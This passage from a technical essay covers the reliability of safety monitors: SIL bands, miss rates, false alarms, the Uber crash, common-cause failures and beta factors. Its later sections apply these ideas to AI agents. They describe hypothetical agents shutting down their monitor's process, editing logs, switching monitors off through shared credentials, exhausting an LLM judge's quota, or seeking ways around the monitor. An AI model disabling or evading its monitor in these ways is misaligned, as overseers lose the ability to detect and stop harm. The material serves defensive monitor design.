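Slides from the 61508 Association, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), express the PFD bands as risk reduction. A SIL 1 monitor reduces the frequency of harm by a factor of 10 to 100, and a SIL 4 monitor by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. The trip in the example above has a PFD in the SIL 2 band if technicians test it every year, but only in the SIL 1 band if they test it every five years. Its hourly failure rate is in the SIL 1 band with either test interval.

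Two measures of reliability are needed because frequent demands soon expose a failed monitor. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that when demands are rare, the relevant measure is the probability that the monitor has already failed when a demand arrives. When demands are frequent, almost every dangerous failure soon leads to a harmful event, so the relevant measure is how often the monitor fails. Harm then cannot occur more often than the monitor fails.

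Suppose the trip tested every year has to act 50 times a year. Multiplying demands by PFD gives 0.44 harmful events a year. But if the trip fails, the next demand comes about a week later, the tank overflows and somebody repairs the trip. Each failure therefore causes at most one harmful event, and the trip fails 0.0175 times a year, so the multiplication overstates the number of harmful events by a factor of about 25.

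A formula that covers both situations multiplies the failure rate by the chance that a demand arrives before the next test does. With δ for the demand rate:

harmful events per year ≈ λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−δτ)) ÷ δτ]

This reduces to the demand rate times PFD when δτ is small and approaches λ when δτ is large. The change is gradual, even around one demand a year, where the simple multiplication overstates the harm by about a third if tests are yearly. Lundteigen and Rausand ask their students why the dividing line should be at one demand a year. Under HSE's rule of thumb for using PFD, the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. The example tank passes with yearly tests, at 0.1, but is doubtful with tests every five years, at 0.5.

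IEC 61511 accepts a single channel for a SIL 2 monitor only if the monitor acts no more than once a year. A SIL 2 monitor that acts more often must keep working after one hardware fault. Lundteigen and colleagues note that IEC 61511 permits either measure for monitors that act more than once a year but not continuously, and gives no guidance on choosing between them.

The choice also affects testing. Their example is a safety valve that must open when pressure builds up in a drum collecting waste gas. At two demands a year, the PFD formula requires 3.6 tests a year. At 20 demands, it requires 36, or 359 if the company tolerates accidents only a tenth as often. They consider such schedules unrealistic and expect so many tests to wear out the equipment. They suggest counting each successful response to a real demand as a test, which seems sensible as long as someone checks that every part worked.

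### Missed cases grow with the number of demands

Frequent demands do not expose a blind spot in the same way. Suppose a software agent attempts 100 hazardous actions a year, and its monitor never breaks but misses 10 per cent of them. Ten hazardous actions get through each year, or 100 if the agent is given ten times as much work of the same kind.

This monitor differs greatly from one that breaks down. The table compares this monitor with the trip tested every year, assuming that the trip recognises every hazard when it works and that somebody repairs it after a harmful event.

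| Demands a year | Harmful events a year: trip that can break | Harmful events a year: monitor that misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 10 |

After a petrol tank overflows, technicians find the failed trip and replace it. After a monitor misses an agent's harmful action, a test may find no fault because nothing is broken. The monitor will miss the next action of the same kind unless developers work out what it failed to recognise and change the monitor. They may not even learn that the action happened. A password that an agent has copied to the wrong place can go unnoticed for months, whereas neighbours notice an overflowing tank.

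For a monitor with both weaknesses, with *m* for the share of hazards it misses while working and demands still rare enough for the PFD formula to apply:

PFD ≈ m + (1 − m) × λτ ÷ 2

With a miss rate of 10 per cent and the yearly-tested hardware from the earlier example, the PFD is 0.108. Testing the hardware every day would reduce it only to 0.100. Improving the hardware therefore does little to lower the PFD until the miss rate is much lower.

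How much lower the miss rate must be depends on the harm. A monitor facing 100 hazardous actions a year could miss only about one in 114,000 to stay within the example tank's 8.8×10⁻⁴ events a year, which is stricter than the SIL 4 band. Most of an agent's mistakes would do far less damage than a petrol explosion, so a looser target may be reasonable. But at a miss rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one harmful action getting through in a year would be 63 per cent, if the misses were independent.

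An average miss rate can also mislead. A monitor that misses 10 per cent of hazardous actions may miss them more or less at random, or it may detect nine kinds every time and a tenth kind never. In the second case, the miss rate depends entirely on what the agent does. If the owner moves the agent to work where every hazard is of the tenth kind, the unchanged monitor will miss them all.

### The time budget

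A monitor that recognises a hazard also has to respond within the time the hazard allows:

time to detect + time to decide + time to intervene < time until the harm is irreversible

Process engineers call the time on the right the process safety time, and measure it from the start of the deviation to the hazardous event. The car standard ISO 26262 has a similar measure, the fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from a fault in the car to a possible hazardous event. Late responses should count towards the PFD, because a monitor that responds too late fails to prevent the harm, as does one that never responds. Comparing average times is not enough, because both times vary. A monitor that takes two seconds on average can still respond too late to a hazard that allows three seconds on average.

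Buncefield shows that having plenty of time to respond is no use if nobody detects the fault. Tank 912 overflowed two hours and 32 minutes after its gauge froze. The control room had one screen for the gauging system, on which supervisors could see only one tank fully at a time. That night, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of others.

According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the gauging system could also compare the movement a supervisor expected in a tank with the measured level and raise an alarm if they disagreed. This function was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 on the night. The Competent Authority mentions such an alarm only for later versions of the system. On either account, the supervisors had no working alarm of this kind to warn them of the frozen reading.

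Intervening would also have taken time. The screen had a red emergency stop button meant to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. Without the high-level switch, stopping the pipeline into Tank 912 required telephoning another terminal or using an emergency call point on a neighbouring site.

The supervisors also could not be sure how much time they had before a tank filled. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in that pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. A tank with 100 cubic metres of free space would fill in 11 minutes at the lower rate and in under 7 at the higher one. The supervisors had brought in a small alarm clock, which they sometimes used as a reminder that a tank was nearly full, but it would go off at the right time only if the flow stayed as they expected.

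HSE and the Environment Agency later secured convictions against five companies, including the switch's manufacturer and the contractor that installed it. HSE's *Buncefield response* puts the combined fines and costs at almost £10 million.

### Approval before an action or review after it

A blocking monitor removes much of the time pressure by making the primary system wait, so a slow decision does not let a hazardous action through. It also delays every harmless action. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one after another, and the monitor needs two seconds for each, the agent spends over five and a half hours a day waiting.

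Developers can limit the delay by setting a deadline for the monitor's answer, but they then have to decide what the system does when the deadline passes. If it allows the action, a monitor that answers late gives no protection, and late answers are most likely when the monitor is busiest. If it refuses the action, a monitor that crashes halts the agent, so somebody will notice quickly and the crash is no longer a latent fault. A monitor that keeps running but approves everything would still go unnoticed.

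An after-the-fact monitor does not delay the work, but waiting for the next review uses up some of the time available to respond. Suppose a reviewer checks an agent's actions every 24 hours, detects every hazardous one, and needs two hours to check and reverse it. If the damage becomes irreversible after eight hours, the reviewer can prevent it only when the action happened in the last six hours before the review. That is a quarter of the day, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.75. With hourly reviews, the longest delay is three hours, so every response is in time.

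After-the-fact review is therefore enough when people can still undo the harm after the longest gap between reviews, plus the time needed to check an alert and act on it. It may be enough for changes to a document with earlier versions saved, or for a payment that the bank can cancel until the next morning. A 30-minute target for alerts, such as OpenAI's, could be fast enough for the payment. After-the-fact review is not enough for an email containing a customer database, because nobody can reliably take the email back.

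Reviewing actions afterward can also be enough for harms that are tolerable individually and serious only in large numbers, if the reviewer spots the pattern early. For an agent with varied tasks, it may make sense to require approval for the few irreversible actions and review the rest later. Whatever sorts the actions then becomes part of the monitor, because an irreversible action put in the wrong group would be reviewed only after it was done.

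### False alarms and the people who receive them

Hazardous actions are usually rare among everything a primary system does, so a low rate of false alarms can still produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the agent takes a million actions a year and 100 of them are hazardous. Its monitor flags 90 of those, along with 1 per cent of the harmless actions. That makes 9,999 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general:

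share of alarms that are real = ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f]

Here *p* is the share of actions that are hazardous, *s* the share of hazardous actions that the monitor flags and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, the number of false alarms for each real one depends mainly on *f*. If *f* is 1%, even a monitor that flags every hazardous action produces about 100 false alarms for each real one.

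At ten minutes each, the 10,089 alarms would take nearly 1,700 hours a year to review, about one full-time job. The reviewer would see a real hazard about every four days, among more than a hundred false alarms. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, so it would be easy to start skimming. If the reviewer then overlooked half of the real alarms, the monitor's own test results would stay the same, but 55 of the 100 hazardous actions would get through, compared with 10 if the reviewer acted on every alarm.

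The operator might raise the threshold instead. Suppose this reduces false alarms to 0.1 per cent of harmless actions, but the monitor then flags only 70 of the hazardous ones. The reviewer now gets about three alarms a day. If the reviewer can read each one properly, 30 hazardous actions get through instead of 55. On these invented figures, the less sensitive monitor prevents more harm. Whether a real one would do so depends on how reviewers' attention changes with the number of alarms.

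When a monitor blocks actions without a reviewer, every false alarm stops useful work. This gives the people affected a reason to ask for a higher threshold or for permission to switch the monitor off.

People can disregard alarms even when they are accurate. At Buncefield, pressure on storage space led supervisors to sometimes let the petrol rise past the "high" alarm, and occasionally past the "high-high" alarm. Anyone in the control room could also change the gauging system's alarm settings, although the Competent Authority found no indication that this contributed to the accident.

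False alarms can also cause accidents more directly. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a railway signalling system that trips without cause. Until staff have a full picture of the situation, they have to direct trains by hand and are more likely to let two trains onto the same section of track.

### The Uber crash

Uber delayed emergency braking in its self-driving test cars because it was concerned about false alarms. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

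The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. Uber's system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within those limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. That left about 3.5 seconds to recognise the danger.

The system took 4.4 seconds to recognize the hazard. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and its software classified the woman at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.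 The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

The one-second delay then began. Uber had programmed the system to hold back emergency braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The company told investigators it feared false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The fear had some basis, since unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

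After that second, the car could no longer stop in time within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would only soften the impact, so it sounded a warning and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The operator in the driver's seat was meant to be the main safeguard in an emergency, but she received no alert when the one-second delay began. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, so if a hazard had arisen at a random moment, there was about a one-in-three chance that she would have been looking down. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it.

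The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's distraction as part of the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one under five months before the crash.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which the car switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

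Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. Uber's system recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds later than that, but a delay followed. In 17 of the variations the Volvo system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

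After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep the record of an object's earlier movements when the object's classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only make an impact less severe. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber told investigators that the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, about twice the time the car needed to stop.

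## Causes that start the hazard and disable the monitor

In Uber's test cars, the software that drove the car also decided when to brake in an emergency, so one wrong prediction kept the car going and delayed the braking. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warns against this kind of design in *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014). If one software task performs an action and also checks it, a task that gets the action wrong will probably get the check wrong too.

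Two components are structurally independent if they share no parts, inputs or causes of failure and neither can influence the other. They can lose that independence in two ways. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables both, as when a flood damages a pump controller and the trip beside it. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes the other's, as when a short circuit in the controller blows a fuse they share and cuts power to the trip. Moving the trip to higher ground would protect it from the flood but not from the blown fuse.

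### When one event does both

The usual defence of a lone monitor is that harm needs a hazard and, separately, a failed monitor. Let *c* be the share of hazards whose cause also disables the monitor, and PFD₀ the monitor's PFD for all other hazards. Then:

PFD = c + (1 − c) × PFD₀

The invented tank, whose trip fails on 1 in 100 demands, overflows about once in 1,100 years. If one in 20 of its gauge failures comes from a voltage surge that also destroys the trip, the trip's PFD rises to about 0.06 and the tank overflows about once in 190 years. Even if the trip never failed for any other reason, the tank would overflow about once in 230 years.

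Proof tests give no warning of this. The trip works perfectly until the surge arrives, so it can pass every test for decades.

Under DO-178B, a 1992 standard for aviation software, a monitor reduces the risk only if it is "not rendered inoperative by the same failure condition that causes the hazard" (quoted in Koopman's *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern*, 2014). This is one of several conditions. It allows some sharing between the monitor and the system it monitors, provided that whatever starts the hazard leaves the monitor working.

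IEC 61508-2, the part of the general safety standard that covers hardware and whole systems, requires "sufficient independence", which Morikawa and Matsubara apply to a machine-learning component and its monitor. Engineers must analyse both common-cause and cascading failures between the two and remove the underlying causes. They may then treat the learned component as though safety did not depend on it, but must build the monitor to the safety integrity level that the learned component would otherwise have needed. An overlooked link is therefore dangerous because it can disable the monitor, leaving only a learned component that was not built to a safety standard.

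### Going through what the two sides share

Engineers use dependent-failure analysis to look for causes that could both start the hazard and disable the monitor. They first list everything the primary system and the monitor share, including the people who maintain them and the documents their designs are based on. For each item, they ask how losing it, or getting a wrong output from it, would affect each system.

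Suppose that one computer program fills the invented tank by running a pump, and a second program acts as the trip. The analysis might begin like this:

| Shared item and what goes wrong | Effect on filling | Effect on the trip | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor sticks | Pump keeps running | Trip reads a safe level | A second sensor of another type |
| Control power fails | Controller cannot stop the pump | Trip cannot power the valve shut | A spring that shuts the valve on loss of power |
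| Processor freezes | Pump keeps running | Checking stops | A separate processor |
| Software misreads high levels | Pump keeps running | Trip reads a safe level | Different software, or a simple switch |
| Network fails | Stop command never reaches the pump | Close command never reaches the valve | A direct wire to the valve |
| One password opens both | A mistaken user can start the pump | The same user can turn the trip off | Separate accounts |
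| One technician sets both wrongly | Gauge reads too low | Trip point is too high | A second technician checks the trip |
| Specification gives the wrong tank height | Controller fills past the true limit | Trip acts too late | Someone measures the tank |

Every cause in the table affects both the filling and the trip, so each needs a remedy or a reason to accept it. This differs from an ordinary demand on the trip, where the fault affects only the filling, and from a latent fault, which affects only the trip. Koopman recommends treating failures that one cause can produce together as seriously as a single point of failure.

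Sharing a sensor is especially dangerous because the monitor and the system it checks can then agree even when both are wrong. NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an oven with two computers and one temperature sensor. If the sensor fails, both computers are wrong, and comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. A second sensor helps, although the computers may still share other causes of failure.

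Koopman describes one such cause in a car with two sensors on a pedal. If both signals pass through the same analogue-to-digital converter, a fault in that chip can corrupt both. He therefore wants two separate chips to process the signals, and each chip to compare the readings. If only one chip compares them, a fault in it could cause it to misread a signal and still report that the readings match.

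Shared services are easy to miss because they don't appear in the diagram of either device. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a field study for the Norwegian petroleum industry, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) describe a facility where some emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. The valves needed hydraulic power to close, and all drew it from one unit that staff had recently overhauled and flushed. Air had probably remained in the lines. Because the valves all depended on that unit and its overhaul, they were not independent safeguards.

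The study separates the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor, the feature that exposes several components to it. Sand in a pipe can wear out a valve, and two similar valves in the same pipe can wear out together. Engineers can fit a sand filter to remove the root cause, or move or change one valve to weaken the coupling. Similarly, a calibration error on one level sensor does limited damage, but if the same person calibrates every sensor on a vessel, they may all be wrong by the same amount.

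Separation and diversity protect against different causes. Two copies of a program in different buildings can survive a fire in one of them, but a bug in the program will affect both. Using two different programs may avoid the bug, but if they run on the same computer, both will stop when it loses power. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) combines separation and diversity in a design for a self-driving car. Its safety channel runs on its own controller, takes data from dedicated sensors over a second network and uses simpler algorithms than the main driving system. A further emergency channel uses no sensors and only stops the car.

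The analysis must also trace every connection through which a fault could spread between the primary system and the monitor. The monitor needs connections to observe the primary system and to intervene in it. Koopman insists that the monitor be able to intervene without the primary system's help. If a chip controlling a car's throttle misbehaves, the monitor should be able to reset it through a dedicated wire and close the throttle itself. A software message requesting a reset is not enough. He adds that the faulty chip must have no way to block the intervention, even if a software defect would otherwise cause it to do so.

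Engineers cannot separate everything, but they can justify a shared item if losing it leaves the system safe, as when a shared power supply fails and a spring-loaded valve shuts. If they accept a shared item because it fails rarely enough, they should enter its failure frequency separately in the calculation. Hauge and colleagues say the shared hydraulic unit should ideally have had such an entry.

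### The beta factor

Some shared causes escape the analysis or are too varied to list one by one. To allow for them, engineers use the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that also strike its redundant partner. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, traces the model to the nuclear industry in 1974. It divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ. For two similar channels, either of which can stop the hazard:

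joint PFD ≈ [(1 − β) × PFD]² + β × PFD

If two channels each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻², and 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from shared causes (β = 0.05), the independent part of the joint PFD is 0.0095², or about 0.9×10⁻⁴, and the common-cause part is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5×10⁻⁴. The joint PFD is therefore near 6×10⁻⁴, six times the 10⁻⁴ obtained by multiplying the two PFDs. If technicians test both channels on the same day, the independent part grows by about a third, because both channels are most likely to have failed just before the next test, but the total hardly changes because most of it comes from shared causes.

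| β | Joint PFD of two channels, each at 10⁻² | SIL band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 1% | 2.0×10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 5% | 5.9×10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 10% | 1.1×10⁻³ | 2 |
| 15% | 1.6×10⁻³ | 2 |
| 20% | 2.1×10⁻³ | 2 |

Improving the channels or adding a third lowers the joint PFD by less than multiplying the channel PFDs would suggest. If each channel's PFD falls to 10⁻³ while β stays at 5 per cent, the joint PFD is 5×10⁻⁵, about 50 times the figure from multiplication. When any one of three channels is enough, a table from IGEM, the British professional body for gas engineers, gives a factor of 0.4 by which to multiply β. With three of the original channels, the joint PFD would then be about 2×10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁶ from multiplication. IGEM calls such factors "a matter of conjecture", with no empirical data behind them, and sees no justification for more than one significant figure.

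The value of β itself has only slightly better support. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 but have no field data answer 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, such as separation of the channels. Experts chose the score for each answer, and the total determines β. *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, an article by exida, which sells software for these calculations, gives the standard's range as 0.5 to 5 per cent for programmable electronics and 1 to 10 per cent for field equipment such as sensors and valves.

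Field data from the petroleum industry suggest higher values of β. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian installations and asked operating staff about unclear cases. They proposed values from 11 per cent for pressure safety valves to 20 per cent for fire dampers. A 2013 industry handbook had given 5 to 7 per cent for the same equipment groups, and such figures generally came from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. A pair of channels like the one in the table stays in the SIL 3 band only if β is below about 9 per cent. At the field values, the same design drops to SIL 2.

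These new values are uncertain too. The figure for fire dampers rests on 44 dangerous hidden failures, of which 23 belonged to common-cause events. For the same type of equipment, some installations had no common-cause events while others had very many. Maintenance notes often left out the cause, so reviewers sometimes had to infer it from several similar devices failing in the same way. They also had to convert failure counts into β factors. Common-cause events accounted for 68 of the 279 dangerous hidden failures of shutdown valves, or 24 per cent, but the suggested β is 12 per cent. The count included valves in different places that failed together but did not back each other up. It excluded cases where a shared cause disabled one valve before one year's test and another before the next year's.

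Govardhan Rao, by contrast, argues that the IEC 61508 checklist often makes β too high, which leads designers to add unnecessary safeguards. Both findings could be right, since they concern different industries. She also found that most common-cause failures in railway records came from operation, whereas the checklist concentrates on design. A railway could therefore score well on the checklist and still be exposed to the most common causes of these failures. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), the successor to the 2013 handbook, revised the β values again using much more operating experience.

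Given this disagreement, a designer should calculate the joint PFD for a range of β values and see whether the decision changes. The model describes only similar components doing the same job, so for a monitor and the system it watches, *c* has to come from an analysis of that pair. Hauge and colleagues did not intentionally count cascading failures, which fit the model badly and are hard to recognise in maintenance records. β also covers only broken components, so it does not account for hard cases that two working monitors may both miss.

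### Four designs for a highway pilot

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models how shared causes affect whole designs. It compares four architectures for a highway pilot, a system that drives on motorways without human supervision.

- In triple modular redundancy, three channels each do the entire driving task, and two identical voters look for a majority.
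- In the channel-wise design, one monitor checks both the main driving system and a fallback that can bring the car to a stop.
- In the layer-wise design, the main system and the fallback each have their own monitor.
- In AD-EYE, a monitor checks whether the main system stays within set limits, but nothing checks the fallback.

All four designs can also use a stored manoeuvre to stop the car when no component can give a trustworthy command. Two identical selectors, or voters in the first design, pass commands to the brakes and steering.

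The model assumes that each complex component, such as a driving channel or a monitor, fails once in 100,000 hours on average. Voters and selectors fail a tenth as often. In the baseline, 87.5 per cent of the complex components' failures are independent and the rest have shared causes. A failed component gives wrong output in 30 per cent of cases and no output in the rest, and it is never repaired. The stored manoeuvre succeeds 85 per cent of the time.

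Over periods of up to 35,000 operating hours, the layer-wise design was the least likely to reach an unsafe state, and the channel-wise design generally came next. Triple redundancy was the best at keeping the car running, provided that its healthy channels seldom disagreed. When they disagreed once in 10,000 hours, it became the worst design both at keeping the car running and at avoiding unsafe states, because the car repeatedly resorted to a manoeuvre that sometimes failed. When the model ran until every car had stopped or become unsafe, AD-EYE had the highest share of safe endings. Designs that kept operating after a first failure did worse on that measure because further failures had time to accumulate.

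The researchers then raised the independent share to 0.95 from a low value that the paper gives as both 0.80 and 0.85. More independence shortened the average time to failure in every design, because the total failure rate of each component stayed the same. When components fail together, one event accounts for several failures, so the events are further apart. The ranking of the designs by average time to failure did not change, and the share of safe endings did not change noticeably.

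Shared causes may matter more than the model's results indicate, because the model assumes that they never affect the voters and selectors and that the stored manoeuvre keeps its 85 per cent chance of success whatever has failed. It therefore excludes a power failure that disables the driving channels, the selectors and the brakes together. A dependent-failure analysis would examine those last safeguards most closely. The paper also warns that its parameters are preliminary estimates and that nobody has checked the results against real vehicles.

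Latent faults can also make a system's average time to failure misleadingly long. In AD-EYE, the average rose when a larger share of failures produced wrong output, partly because a faulty fallback could go unnoticed while the car drove on.

### What an AI agent and its monitor may share

The monitor for an AI agent is often another program, so it is easy to run it on the same machine as the agent, with the same accounts and records. The standards quoted above predate such agents, but a developer can still ask the same question about them, which is what single event would both set the agent on a harmful course and stop the monitor from acting.

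One possible shared cause is the environment in which the agent works. Suppose the monitor runs as a process on the agent's own virtual machine. Someone asks the agent to free up memory, and it shuts down every process it does not recognise, including the monitor, before deleting files that people still need. A runaway script could also fill the memory until the monitor freezes, without the agent deciding to shut anything down. Fu and colleagues include memory exhaustion and operating-system crashes among the shared-resource faults in their driving system. They keep one monitor beside each driving function to detect problems quickly, and add others outside, up to a separate controller. A developer could keep a fast local monitor for an agent in the same way if an outside program detects when the monitor stops responding. That program should be able to suspend the machine or cut its network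 connection, because a message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent complies.

The monitor relies on records to detect hazards. If the agent writes those records, one mistake can corrupt both the work and the evidence. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it has copied a database will log a successful copy and delete the original, and the monitor will not detect the error. This can happen without any intent to deceive. An agent with permission to edit the log could also erase entries while tidying up. To avoid these problems, the tools, or a gateway between the agent and the tools, can record each action in a store that the agent cannot change. That record can still be incomplete, since a gateway may log the command that started a downloaded script but not what the script did afterwards.

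If an agent and its monitor share credentials, a single event can affect both. An agent whose account can edit the monitor's settings can raise a threshold or switch the monitor off while fixing an error message. Anyone who steals the shared key controls both. If staff revoke the key in an emergency, they may stop the agent but also lock out the monitor they could have used to find out what the agent had already done. Separate accounts solve this, provided the monitor can suspend the agent and the agent cannot alter the monitor.

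A shared usage limit can create the same problem in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose the agent and an LLM judge share one quota of requests to a model provider. An agent stuck in a loop may send thousands of harmful requests and exhaust the quota, leaving the judge unable to respond. If the system allows actions when the judge does not respond, the loop has both started the hazard and disabled the protection against it.

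A web page with hidden instructions may reach both the agent and the monitor. If both run on the same model, one faulty update can change both. The agent's instructions and the monitor's rules may also come from one policy document. If that document doesn't list customer emails as confidential, the agent sends them and the monitor approves. This dependence is hard to remove because the agent and the monitor need some shared definition of what is forbidden. However, a developer can ask someone who wrote neither the instructions nor the rules to look for omissions.

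Unlike a jammed valve, an agent may look for a way around whatever blocks its task, and that may include the monitor. Its chance of success depends on its abilities, instructions and permissions, so a β taken from valves and sensors cannot be used to estimate it. Developers can do more by removing the permissions through which the agent could reach the monitor, and then trying to disable the monitor from the agent's own account.

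## Whether separately built monitors miss the same cases

Two monitors can have separate sensors, power supplies and staff, and still miss the same hazards even when both work as designed. In the IIHS tests, two automatic braking systems did badly with reflective clothing. If one car carried both systems, with nothing shared between them, the second would probably miss many of the pedestrians that the first missed.

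The chance that two monitors both miss a case equals the product of their miss rates only if the monitors are statistically independent, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other. Structural independence does not guarantee this, because some cases are harder than others.

### Why hard cases break the multiplication

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that if some inputs are more likely than others to make a version fail, separately written versions will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The proof also applies to monitors.

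Competent teams could build many different monitors for the same job. For each hazardous case *x*, let the difficulty θ(*x*) be the share of all these possible monitors that would miss it. A monitor picked at random misses a case picked at random with probability E[θ], the average difficulty of the cases that come up in use.

Now pick two monitors, each without regard to the other. On any one case, both miss with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Averaging over all cases gives:

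P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the miss rates, and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty from case to case. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all the cases that come up are equally difficult. Otherwise, two separately built monitors from this population miss more cases together, on average, than multiplying their miss rates predicts.

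Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 hazardous actions, of which 200 are hard to recognise:

| | Easy actions | Hard actions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a monitor misses one | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Missed by one monitor | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Missed by both of two monitors | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Missed by all of three monitors | 0.1 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

Multiplying the average miss rates would predict 10 joint misses for two monitors and one for three. In the formula, the squared mean and the variance are both 0.01, so the joint miss rate for two monitors is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

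The first monitor stops most of the easy actions, so most of those that get past it are hard. A second monitor misses 10 per cent of all the actions but 20 per cent of the ones that the first monitor missed. A third misses more than a quarter of those that got past the first two. Each extra monitor still catches some of the remaining actions, but a smaller share than the one before. If the 10 per cent average came instead from one kind of action that every monitor always misses, extra monitors would catch nothing more.

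Adding versions to a majority vote makes a wrong majority more likely on any input that more than half of all possible versions get wrong. Monitors avoid this problem if any one of them can stop an action, but each monitor then adds its own false alarms.

### Monitors built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both monitors come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller published a more general model in 1989, in which the two teams work by different methods, A and B. A case then has two difficulties, one for each method, and the variance becomes a covariance:

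P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two monitors miss fewer cases in common than independent monitors would. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts this result and applies it to AI systems that write, defend and test software.

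Suppose the second monitor in the example uses a different method. It misses 5 per cent of the 200 actions that were hard for the first monitor and 11.25 per cent of the other 800, so it still misses 10 per cent overall. An action gets past both monitors 7.5 times in 1,000, compared with 10 if their misses were independent and 20 if both monitors used the first method.

Using different methods does not guarantee a negative covariance. Ghanem points out that the covariance is zero or positive if some underlying difficulty makes both monitors worse. For example, a command hidden in several layers of encoding might defeat both a pattern-matching rule and a language model reading the same text.

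The formula also applies to a primary system and its monitor. Ghanem considers a builder that creates flaws and a checker that looks for them, and compares two of the checker's miss rates:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the builder's own flaws ÷ miss rate on flaws planted independently

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If an LLM judge misses 10 per cent of planted flaws but 30 per cent of those made by the model it watches, the ratio is 3. A developer who had tested the judge only on planted flaws would expect only a third as many misses as actually occur.

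### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers already relied on separately written programs when Eckhardt and Lee published their proof. The Airbus A310 used two for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways turned signals red if two programs disagreed. Comparing two programs cannot detect an error that both make in the same way.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions, all from the same specification, of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common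 set might have removed faults that several programs shared.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

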